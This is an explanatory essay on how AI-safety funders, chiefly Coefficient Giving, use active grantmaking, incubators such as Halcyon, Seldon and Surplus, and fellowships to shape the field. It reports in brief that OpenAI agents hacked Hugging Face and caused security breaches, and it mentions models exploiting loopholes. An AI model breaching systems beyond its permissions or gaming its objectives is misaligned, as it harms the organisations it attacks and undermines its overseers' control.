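# How philanthropies influence AI by means other than grants

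## What a philanthropy can do besides making grants

A philanthropy is an organisation or a person that spends private money on a public purpose. It usually does this through grants, which fund charitable work without requiring repayment or ownership in return. Since about 2015, a small group of philanthropies has tried to influence how companies develop artificial intelligence and how governments oversee it. The best documented of them worry about severe risks, such as AI systems that help people build biological weapons or that escape human control. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Two of its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, give a common justification in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*: companies have weak commercial incentives to pay for safety, so somebody outside the market has to.

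Philanthropies that make grants also start organisations, recruit people, write policy papers, arrange meetings between rivals, advise other donors, buy shares and sit on boards. They mostly use these methods where a grant does not work.

### How an ordinary grant works

The funder first invites applications. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving published a list of technical research topics and expected to spend roughly $40 million on proposals over five months. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), that call helped raise its giving for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025.

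A staff member then investigates each serious proposal. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient, separates how much the project would achieve if it went well from how likely the applicants are to carry it out well. Grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, colleagues' opinions and the record of similar grants, and use calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will come to a conference. Because applicants have reason to exaggerate their record, the investigator also consults former colleagues and neutral experts. The funder then decides whether to attach conditions, such as restricting the money to one project or promising more if the recipient reaches a milestone.

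Approval can be quick. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, which went through 12 days after the first conversation. Once the money arrives, the recipient runs the project and the grantmaker checks in, perhaps once a year or as often as every other week.

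Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking*, calls this evaluation of incoming proposals passive grantmaking. This passivity has merit because recipients usually know their own area better than the funder does. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, warns in his letter against the opposite habit, in which a funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Grantmakers are also less passive than the term suggests. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* lists strategic advice, memos, introductions and the hiring of other grantmakers among the job's ordinary tasks.

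### Where grants stop working

Active grantmaking means finding a founder for a project that nobody has proposed, which a funder cannot do by only reading applications. Berger writes that many of Coefficient's best grants needed a founder before there was anything to fund, and that these grants were far above the organisation's bar for funding. Finding founders takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient is already short of staff time.

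Money also has little effect on an actor that has plenty. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. By December 2026 OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information. At that rate $30 million would last just under six hours, and $1 billion about eight days. OpenAI can also raise more money. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) describes one part of a funding round that closed in November. A philanthropy that wants such a company to act differently needs something else to offer or withhold, such as a vote on the board or research the company finds useful.

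Finally, a grant is an agreement between two parties, and some changes need several parties to act together. Suppose each of three frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) would accept an extra month of testing if the other two did the same. A funder that pays one of them to test for longer leaves that company a month behind and gives its rivals no reason to follow. Cari Tuna, who supplies most of Coefficient's money with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, says in Forbes India's *Change agents* that competitive pressure is immense and that managing the risks takes coordination across companies and countries.

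### The instruments

The table compares the other instruments with the ordinary grant. Convening means bringing chosen people or organisations together so they can reach an understanding they would not reach separately. A purchase promise commits the funder to buy a product if someone makes it.

| Instrument | What the funder puts in | Whose behaviour it hopes to change | How far it can undo the step |
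|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | Money, some staff time | The recipient, who can do more of what it proposed | It can refuse to renew, but cannot recover what the recipient has spent |
| Starting an organisation | Staff time, early money, advice | A founder, and later the field around the new organisation | It can stop paying, though other donors may keep the organisation alive |
| Recruiting and placing people | Money for training or salaries, introductions | Individuals, and through them their employers | Hardly at all, once people have changed careers |
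| In-house research and policy work | Staff time, reputation | Officials, researchers and the funder's own staff | It can correct a paper more easily than a law that rests on it |
| Convening | Reputation, staff time, modest sums | Parties that will not move alone | Participants can leave, but cannot forget what they heard |
| Advising donors and pooling money | Staff time, judgement, reputation | Other donors | Donors can stop listening at any time; grants already paid stand |
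| Investments, purchase promises and prizes | Capital, or a promise to pay for a result | Companies and inventors | It can sell shares if it finds a buyer; a binding promise holds |
| A seat or stake in a developer | Money, a director's time, votes, reputation | The developer's managers | A director can resign and an owner can sell, but the company keeps whatever growth the money bought |
| Control of a developer by a nonprofit | Votes, and directors' time | The whole company | A nonprofit that gives up control may never regain it |

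The last column deserves more weight in AI than in many other fields. Many safety funders consider acceleration, meaning faster growth of AI capabilities, a harm, and a funder that helps a developer grow cannot undo that growth by selling its shares. It can, however, reuse the proceeds. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces a promise to use proceeds from AI and biosecurity companies to fund bed nets.

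Donors can also give things other than cash. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori donate computing capacity to scientists and universities. Such a gift works much like an ordinary grant and has the same limits.

### Legal forms

Most of the large funders in this field are American, and US tax law determines which instruments each of them may use. A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company. It must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, and tax penalties keep it from lobbying. It may make programme-related investments, which are loans or share purchases made mainly for a charitable purpose and not for profit. The payout rule does not specify who must receive the money. JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp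 7,29 Triliun* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, over three quarters of it to another nonprofit that Musk had founded.

A public charity draws its support from a wider range of sources. It has no comparable payout rule and may lobby within limits, but it may not back political candidates. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when they pay money in and can recommend recipients later, but the charity legally controls the money.

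An advocacy group organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may lobby without a fixed limit and do some election work, but its donors get no charitable deduction. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account in a campus paper, claims that Anthropic is the main funder of one such group, Public First, and that Public First supplies most of a political action committee's money.

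A philanthropic limited liability company is an ordinary business that its owner chooses to run for public ends. It can invest, lobby and give to campaigns with few of the restrictions that apply to charities, but its owner gets no charitable deduction for putting money into it.

Rich donors combine these forms. In late 2025, Tuna and Moskovitz had about $10 billion in their private foundation, Good Ventures, and additional money in donor-advised funds, while Moskovitz personally held another $11 billion, according to Forbes India.

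Laws can also prevent philanthropies from using most of these methods. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes how independent AI safety work in China has almost no money, even though the country has over 500 billionaires. The article attributes much of this to rules that steer private giving towards state-approved public services. China's 2016 Charity Law places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

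### The main funders in late 2026

80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient alone committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and the growth of the field. 80,000 Hours puts Coefficient's 2025 AI safety total at over $400 million, so the two probably define AI safety differently. For 2026, Coefficient expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI grants, plus money from other donors. By September it was on track to commit more than $1 billion. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

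Coefficient also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. It was on track to give $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). In that interview, Berger says Coefficient spent about a tenth as much as the Gates Foundation in 2025.

No other specialist funder operates on a similar scale. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for safety work through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Lightcone Commons, a new platform for pooling donations, anticipated about $20 million in its first round. Some funders have other priorities. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes awards for schools adopting AI and for giving communities a say in how AI is used.

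The OpenAI Foundation has far more assets than any of them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of that year. Its grantmaking has since increased. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports $1 billion in new grant commitments over the eight months to December 2026.

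All these figures could fall together if AI companies crashed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are themselves heavily invested in AI.

### Counterfactual and additionality

The amount a funder spends is a poor guide to the difference the funder makes. Judging that difference requires knowing the counterfactual, or what would have happened if the funder had not acted. Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the funder's contribution.

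Suppose a funder pays $1 million for a course that trains 20 safety researchers. If the funder had declined, there was a 60% chance that another donor would have paid for it and a 40% chance that nobody would have. The counterfactual is therefore 0.6 × 20 = 12 researchers on average. The funder added the other 8, so additionality is 8/20, or 40%. Each additional researcher cost $125,000, compared with $50,000 for each researcher trained. The funder also saved the other donor $600,000 on average, and the value of that saving depends on how the other donor uses the money.

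In practice nobody knows the 60%. 80,000 Hours argues that people tend to set it too high, because donors overlook many good projects and a late grant can be worthless. It cites two researchers who left a major AI lab and founded an organisation with Coefficient's seed money. Both had other job offers, and Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly. 80,000 Hours also concedes that a project may lack a funder for good reason. Berger told Smith that safety infrastructure such as Redwood Research, a technical lab that Coefficient supports, clearly would not exist without philanthropy. That may well be true of philanthropy as a whole, but any single funder makes less difference if another would have stepped in.

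Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a disagreement over the effects of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI. Critics hold that the grant contributed substantially to OpenAI's success and so accelerated AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety. But if OpenAI could have replaced the money that easily, the size of the grant gave Open Philanthropy little bargaining power, and any influence must have come from the grant's terms.

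### Why results are hard to measure

Even a funder that knew its counterfactuals would struggle to say whether it had reduced the risk. Campos and Schiff first point out that the events these funders fear are rare. Extinction could happen only once, so there are no past cases to show what prevents it. If no catastrophe comes, nobody can tell whether a particular programme prevented it or it was never going to happen. Environmental funders, by contrast, can measure water quality or carbon dioxide emissions.

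AI funders therefore rely on indirect indicators, and Campos and Schiff argue that the choice of indicator depends on what the funder already believes about AI. For example, Coefficient reports that over 80% of alumni of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, work full-time in AI safety and security, and that they make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. A funder who thinks those companies handle the risk better than their rivals would count this as success. Others in the same community consider OpenAI and Anthropic the most to blame for accelerating AI and doubt that their safety work makes up for it. They could see the same results as evidence that MATS helps the wrong companies.

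Sometimes it is unclear even whether an effect is good or bad. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports this community, closed one of its core programmes because of serious doubts over whether it had done good or harm. A philanthropy can partly address this problem by paying people to challenge its views. Berger and Oehlsen describe an essay contest meant to change Open Philanthropy's views on AI risk. The top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged those views.

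Feedback is also less scarce than it was when Campos and Schiff wrote. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that early bets such as Redwood had turned out well. The episode is decent evidence that Redwood was useful after a failure, but it does not show whether the lab's earlier research had made such failures rarer.

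## Starting new organisations

Coefficient Giving has no organisation like Redwood Research to fund for most of the AI work it wants done. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy team, said in late 2025 that Coefficient had funded dozens of AI projects over ten years, yet no significant project was working on most of the activities he thought would help the world cope with advanced AI. He thinks the main reason is that funders get few good applications for most of the work they want.

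A funder can incubate a new organisation, which means helping to start it with an idea, a founder, early money, advice or services. Funders differ mainly in whether they begin with a gap and look for a founder to fill it, or begin with a promising person and leave the project open.

### Active grantmaking

Active grantmaking starts with identifying a gap. Several of the gaps on Muehlhauser's list are in computer security. He wants software that lets companies develop and run AI models in a confidential computing environment, where data stays encrypted even while a processor works on it. He also wants router software that helps companies block attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Other gaps concern governments. They include policy advice in countries that matter for AI but get little attention, ways for companies or countries to de-escalate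 a crisis, and technology for checking compliance with an AI treaty. The list also includes better tracking of AI incidents and better model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. In spring 2026 Muehlhauser also named a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

To start a scorecard organisation, for example, Coefficient's staff would first work out what existing scorecards lack. They would then outline an organisation that could do better, including which companies it would grade and on what, who would have to trust the grades, and roughly how many people it would employ. Next they would look for somebody to run it, perhaps a former auditor who has not considered leaving their current job. If that person wanted to grade companies on security alone, staff would have to decide whether the narrower project still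 filled the gap. Coefficient expects to adapt its plans in this way to the founder's strengths and views. It then funds the project and helps the founder start quickly.

Muehlhauser thinks Coefficient has done this several times with great success, though this is a funder's assessment of its own projects. Staff spend most of the extra time deciding what to build and finding someone to build it, since the final approval can be quick.

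In late 2025 Coefficient advertised for recruiters whose only job would be to help its teams find founders, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. By spring it had also moved more of its grantmakers' effort to active grantmaking. Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient now expected powerful AI sooner and had still not received good applications for many critical gaps. Coefficient closed one of its public calls for proposals because it did not have enough staff to run it alongside active grantmaking.

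Other funders have reached the same conclusion. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the effective altruism community, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. It expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to absorb it. The new fund plans to give early and quickly, and to tolerate failures.

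### Starting from the founder

Mike McCormick, a former venture capitalist, started Halcyon Futures, a San Francisco nonprofit, in 2023. It looks for people who have run companies or large teams, or held senior posts in government or universities, and helps them move into work on AI risk, often before they know what that work will be.

McCormick explains this choice of people in The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick*. AI safety grew out of a young community centred on Berkeley. He thinks a 40-year-old executive at a conference full of 23-year-olds sees few peers and tends to drift away. Halcyon tries to give such people peers through private retreats and introductions to researchers, investors and donors. It also makes career transition grants, which support people while they leave a job and work out what to do next. Most of the people it works with get no grant, because they are well off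 or can switch quickly without one. McCormick considers the introductions more important than the grants.

MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, a page for prospective research fellows, describes a project in which fellows would search through thousands of people in Halcyon's contact database and match them with its companies and other priorities. The project covers AI safety, pandemic prevention and cybersecurity.

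Halcyon only later added a venture fund, which buys shares in young companies. McCormick had found at his old firm that investments were too narrow a tool because they could not pay for policy work, nonprofit research or public communication. But he also came to think that big companies would solve a good part of the problem. He wants the fund to be a founder's first investor. Between a quarter and a third of its investments have gone to people the nonprofit had already helped. One was the founder of the AI Underwriting Company, who received a career grant while deciding what to do next. The company sells insurance for AI agents, so that a large firm can buy an agent with cover for the damage it might cause. The fund also backs companies whose founders did not go through the nonprofit's career programme. Tech.eu (2026) lists the fund among the investors in a €3.6 million round for Asymmetric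 Security, a British company.

An adviser whose fund profits from start-ups has a conflict of interest, because they have a reason to steer people towards starting companies even where a nonprofit would do more good. McCormick says he does not care whether people start a company or a nonprofit, and Halcyon has helped start many nonprofits.

In the podcast, McCormick credits Halcyon with starting 16 organisations and helping them raise about $250 million in two years. His profile on Founder Lodge, *Halcyon Futures*, gives more than 20 organisations and $300 million. Granted AI, a directory of grants, says Halcyon has advised over 100 people and that its fund holds at least 13 companies. The first two sets of figures are McCormick's own, and none of the figures show how much the founders would have done without Halcyon. This matters more for Halcyon than for most incubators because it chooses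 people who are good at raising money. McCormick told his interviewer that some such founders do raise $20 million elsewhere.

### Cohorts and accelerators

Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme of the nonprofit Ambitious Impact, starts by comparing ideas for new charities and picking the most promising. It then takes in applicants, trains them, pairs them up as co-founders and presents their plans to seed donors. Coefficient Giving credits it with helping to launch more than 50 nonprofits. Most of its work has been in global health and animal welfare, where researchers can often estimate what an idea will achieve before anyone tries it. AI safety has fewer such estimates, and an idea may be out of date by the time the charity opens a few months later.

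An accelerator gives young companies money, advice and introductions over a few months. Seldon Labs runs one in San Francisco for companies that work on AI security and on checking AI systems. It invests in each company at the start, and it planned to run its second batch, of five to ten teams, from January to April 2026. It reports that companies from its first batch raised more than $10 million in total and won contracts with xAI and Anthropic.

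When a commenter asked what difference the programme had made, its co-founder Esben Kran said Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies, under 6% of the total they raised. He also credited Seldon with the success of one company's whole funding round, with fending off a predatory investor, and with helping the companies become public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The true share may therefore be higher, but the total that an incubator's companies raise can far exceed the amount they raised because of the incubator.

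Catalyze's *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* presents the results of a pilot in London over the winter of 2024/25. Catalyze accepts both teams with an idea for an organisation and people who don't have one yet, and lets them choose whether to form a company or a nonprofit. Some of the eleven organisations got early funding through Catalyze's network of seed donors. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs an incubator that also accepts people without an idea, as well as early-stage organisations.

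The newest programme is Surplus, which Manifund, a nonprofit platform for funding projects, set up with the San Francisco workspace Mox. For three months from late July 2026, it offers founders of software start-ups seed money, advice and the company of other founders. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, planned for 10 to 20 founders at about $100,000 each. Surplus strongly prefers companies to nonprofits and tells applicants it will try to argue them out of taking a grant. It argues that a company quickly finds out whether anybody values its work enough to pay for it, and that charities will soon have a lot of money to spend on services. Manifund would hold shares in the companies on behalf of the donors who funded them. If a company sold at a profit, its donors could give the gains away again.

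| Programme | Whom it takes | Length | Money and ownership | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's active grantmaking | A founder its staff seek out | As long as the search takes | A grant, no ownership | Several |
| Halcyon | Senior people from business, government and universities | No fixed length | Grants to some; shares where its fund invests | Over 20, by its founder's count |
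| Charity Entrepreneurship | Applicants willing to take up a researched idea | A fixed course for each cohort | Seed grants from donors, no ownership | Over 50, by Coefficient's count |
| Seldon Labs | Teams with a young company | January to April 2026 for the second batch | An investment at the start | Five to ten planned for the second batch |
| Catalyze | Individuals and teams, with or without an idea | One winter programme | Seed money from outside donors for some | 11, by its own count |
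| Surplus | 10 to 20 software founders | Three months | About $100,000 per founder, usually for shares | Five to ten planned |

The last column counts launches. Halcyon, Seldon and Catalyze have given figures for launches and money raised, but not for closures. Some AI safety organisations fail early, such as Coordinal, of which Ronak Mehta published a post-mortem in May 2026. Without knowing how many of the eleven organisations from Catalyze's pilot are still operating, nobody can tell how much the pilot added to the field.

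### How Goodfire began

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has gone further than most of the organisations Halcyon helped to start. Eric Ho was running RippleMatch, whose investors included Goldman Sachs, and had started to worry about where AI was heading. McCormick said on The Delphi Podcast that he asked Ho whether he would quit if Halcyon gave career grants to him and RippleMatch's head of AI, and that Ho said yes, spoke to his board and left.

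Before Ho and his future co-founder had a project, Halcyon gave them grants and introduced them to AI researchers and other founders at a retreat. During this time they came across mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model between the question and the answer. Researchers try to find which groups of artificial neurons produce a given output. They may then be able to alter those neurons so that the model is less likely to, say, explain how to build a weapon.

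The pair founded Goodfire, and Halcyon invested in its seed round. Anthropic and the venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed then invested much more, and the company no longer needed a philanthropy to survive. PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* announced a further round, equal to half of all the follow-on money McCormick claims for Halcyon's organisations. A single success can therefore make up much of such a total.

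In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. Seyfferth (2026) covered the report on 16 November in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire* and treats the outcome as open.

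Halcyon got involved early, probably at little cost. Ho was already worried about AI and knew how to raise money, so he might well have founded something in the field without a grant. The retreat is perhaps more likely to have changed the outcome, since he and his colleague had not chosen a subject when they arrived. The $5 billion price is good evidence that a frontier developer wanted Goodfire's technology, but weaker evidence that the technology makes AI safer.

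### What a month of staff time buys

Muehlhauser says a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The lower figure is $2.5 million per month of staff time. That average includes applications, renewals and newly created grantees, so a grantmaker probably moves more per month when working only on applications and renewals.

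The other numbers in this comparison are invented. Suppose a grantmaker spends six months outlining a project and looking for a founder, half of such searches succeed, and each success leads to a first grant of $3 million. The grantmaker then directs an average of $1.5 million per search, or $250,000 a month, which is a tenth of the ordinary rate.

The gap narrows if we count only work that would not have happened without the funder. Suppose that share is 40% for ordinary grants, as in the earlier training course example, and 90% for the new organisation, because nobody else was about to start it. A month of ordinary grantmaking then funds $1 million of additional work ($2.5 million × 0.4), and a month of active grantmaking funds $225,000 ($0.25 million × 0.9). Active grantmaking does more good per month only if a dollar of additional work does at least 4.4 times as much good at the new organisation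 as at an ordinary grantee.

Now suppose the new organisation lasts, and the funder renews its grant twice, for $5 million each time. Each renewal takes half a month of staff time. The average search then leads to 0.5 × (3 + 10) = $6.5 million in grants and takes 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 months of staff time, which is $1 million a month. Of that, $900,000 is additional, so the new organisation needs to do only 1.1 times as much good per dollar.

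| Assumption | How many times as much good a dollar must do in the new organisation |
|---|---|
| Starting case: six months, half of searches succeed, first grant only | 4.4 |
| Only a quarter of searches succeed | 8.9 |
| Ordinary grants are also 90% additional | 10 |
| The search takes three months | 2.2 |
| Every new organisation lasts and receives two renewals | 1.1 |
| Half of the new organisations close before the first renewal | 1.7 |

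The case for active grantmaking depends most on whether the new organisation lasts. An active grant that ends after a year is a very expensive way to spend $3 million, while one that creates a grantee for the next decade can be worth many times the cost of the search. Incubators seldom publish survival rates. Berger's remark that such grants were among Coefficient's best, far above its bar, suggests the multiple is well over 1, but he does not say by how much, and funders naturally remember the searches that worked.

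The calculation also assumes that the funder is short of staff and has money to spare. Muehlhauser says this is true of Coefficient, where hiring one grantmaker fewer usually means that the millions that person would have granted stay in an account for another year. A funder with idle staff and little money would instead compare options by their value per dollar. On the same numbers, a new organisation could then be less than half as good per dollar (0.4 ÷ 0.9) and still be worth starting. Small foundations with spare staff time may therefore have better reason than Coefficient to look for founders.

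### Who should run an incubator

Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, has spent years telling people not to start incubators. He told Chen that he has talked around two dozen people out of it. He objects that they want to incubate kinds of work they have never done well themselves. One of his examples is a fellowship at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The fellowship tried to get people to build AI tools for better reasoning, but its organisers had built none. He contrasts this with Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley accelerator, whose founders had started companies before they advised others.

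He is somewhat less worried about funders. A funder can decide yes or no by asking people who know the field, and it affects an organisation's culture less because it does not tell anybody how to run it. But he distrusts grantmaking as a full-time profession. He thinks Coefficient did better when its staff were part-time researchers who published their ideas, and that it has stopped doing this.

Active grantmaking falls somewhere between the two roles. When Coefficient's staff decide what an organisation should do and who should lead it, they do more than approve or reject proposals. Some of Muehlhauser's hires came straight from university, and probably few of them have run an auditing firm or a security company. He partly makes up for this inexperience by rebuilding the plan around the founder, whose experience then matters more than the grantmaker's. This helps less with choosing which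 gap to fill, because the staff do that before any founder is involved.

Habryka supports Surplus because Chen has built software and institutions that Habryka admires. He is in effect proposing judging incubators by what the people running them have built. This is a sensible test, though his evidence for it is mostly one famous accelerator. Halcyon partly passes because McCormick has founded a venture firm and worked at start-ups, which makes him better qualified to advise on companies than on research. Seldon's Kran co-founded the safety research group Apart Research, and his partner at Seldon came from venture capital and private equity.

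Undergraduates who hear that a lot of money is coming tell Chen they want to help distribute it. This worries him, and he thinks they should start projects instead, because the field will lack projects and people to run them.

### New organisations or proven ones

In spring 2026, a commenter who has picked grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked Muehlhauser why anyone should start new organisations while good existing ones still want money. He named five groups that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which test or study AI systems; MATS, a training programme; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on people for a month or two and moves millions to groups like these. If this works, the commenter could not see why Coefficient needed so many more grantmakers.

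Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might have a gap in its budget. It may want money from other donors so as not to rely on Coefficient. It may have useful ways to spend more, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard for funding. Sometimes it has only recently become able to spend more, and Coefficient cannot recheck every grantee every few months. Or Coefficient may not yet have had time to investigate it. He added that most of the new staff time, at least on his team, would go into strategy and active grantmaking, which take far longer than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's work on applications.

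The point about the bar is a real defence, because a group that has done excellent work with $10 million may do only decent work with the next $10 million, and a new organisation in an empty field could do better. The point about waiting is closer to an admission. On the invented figures above, renewals for all five groups would take two and a half months of staff time and move $50 million, while one search for a founder would take six months. If Coefficient has excellent grantees in its queue, it should probably clear the queue before it looks for founders. But the queue may be short. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year.

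### Founders who leave and companies that drift

Seldon Labs says one of the most likely ways its programme could fail is that strong applicants will join AI companies instead. An incubator cannot match the pay or the access that these companies offer. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor in philosophy, political science or economics. He suspects that access is an even stronger draw, because outsiders cannot see the most advanced systems or the decisions that companies make about them.

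People also leave AI companies to start nonprofits. Two former Google employees started Sampura Research, which plans to combine human and AI judgement to catch models that exploit loopholes. According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, they have raised $6.5 million and have pledges for another $4.2 million. Some researchers still at the companies think commercial pressure is overriding safety, and incubators can try to recruit them. Part of Surplus's pitch is that new organisations can counterbalance the concentration of talent and money in frontier developers.

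A developer can also buy the whole organisation. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, it could immediately use Goodfire's methods on its own models, which might be the best outcome the early backers could want. But Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire, and other developers could lose a supplier. A research group owned by OpenAI would also find it harder to publish awkward findings about OpenAI. A philanthropy that gave two people a career grant would have no say in the sale, and a small early shareholder would have little.

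A company can drift from its mission without being sold. McCormick almost never uses the phrase "AI safety" with investors. He tells them that interpretability makes models safer, easier to steer and better at their tasks, and he takes their enthusiasm as a sign that markets will pay for safety. But markets may be paying mainly for better performance, which amounts to accelerating AI. Whether interpretability is used more for safety or for performance will depend on Goodfire's customers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

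Surplus's argument for companies has a similar weakness. A founder can infer from revenue that somebody values the product, but the customer may value something other than its effect on risk. Habryka and Chen discuss a careers charity that charges employers for every person it places. The charity would have a reason to send people to frontier developers, which pay the most. Chen accepts the danger but still thinks organisations need to capture some of the value they create.

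Incubators mostly guard against mission drift by choosing founders carefully. McCormick says he cares most about motivation and backs people who see the work as a calling. Seldon writes the purpose into a company's legal registration, where it at least remains when the chief executive changes. Neither approach can force a company to turn down a large customer. Habryka expects any busy incubator to produce some people who make the world worse, and who will have a strong incentive to discourage discussion of who did harm. If he is right, an incubator should publish its failures before its alumni are powerful enough to object.

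### Money after the first grant

A nonprofit has no equivalent of Goodfire's later investors, so when its first grant runs out, it usually goes back to the funder that paid for its start. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. If Coefficient changed its mind about Redwood's research, Redwood would need another very large funder willing to support it.

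Muehlhauser lists this problem first among his reasons why good grantees still ask others for money. He also says that money from outside Coefficient is scarcer. Active grantmaking could make grantees' dependence on Coefficient worse. A founder who left a good job because Coefficient's staff suggested a project will find it hard to tell them that the project was a mistake, or to take it in a direction they dislike.

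More donors would help, but many of the expected ones will get rich from shares in AI companies. Stan describes a further $40 billion a year in giving that depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. An organisation that grades AI companies, such as one producing the scorecard Muehlhauser wants, could find that every donor able to replace Coefficient owns shares in the companies it grades.

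## Recruiting people and placing them where decisions are made

Funders can try to influence decisions at institutions they could not create themselves, such as the US Senate or Google DeepMind, by helping capable people get jobs there. They usually pay a specialised nonprofit to find candidates, train them, match each one with a host such as a senator's office, and pay some or all of their salary. The nonprofit hopes they will stay in the field after the funding ends.

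### Where people drop out

Many people start in AI safety with an introductory course. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), one provider, BlueDot Impact, has trained over 4,500 people, some of whom now work at the United Nations, the UK's AI safety institute and major AI companies.

The next step is much more selective. About 2,200 people applied to MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the rest. According to MATS, about 600 then applied to particular mentors and about 120 got offers, or roughly one in 18 of the original applicants.

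Matching fellows with hosts takes time. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technical experts in Washington, invited applications in summer 2026 for placements that mostly start in summer 2027. Opportunity Desk (2026), which reposted the call, says Horizon starts paying a salary only when the placement begins. Horizon reports that nearly 100% of its fellows find a host, but that rate excludes people who didn't apply because they could not wait a year.

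Some funders approach people directly instead of issuing a public call for applicants. 80,000 Hours describes a grantmaker who travelled abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation. Alex Lawsen of Coefficient has done a fair amount of headhunting, especially for seats on grantees' boards. His former colleague Julian Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered this, and his advice and a grant from Coefficient led it to go ahead.

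| Programme | Hosts | Length | Pay | People so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks | Up to two years | $78,000 to over $190,000 a year, plus benefits | Over 85 by August 2025 |
| TechCongress | Offices and committees in the House and Senate | 10 to 12 months | $73,500 or $96,720 a year | Nearly 140 since 2015 |
| MATS | Research mentors | 12 weeks, longer for some | About $5,000 a month, plus housing and computing | About 450 by early 2026 |

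### Fellowships in government

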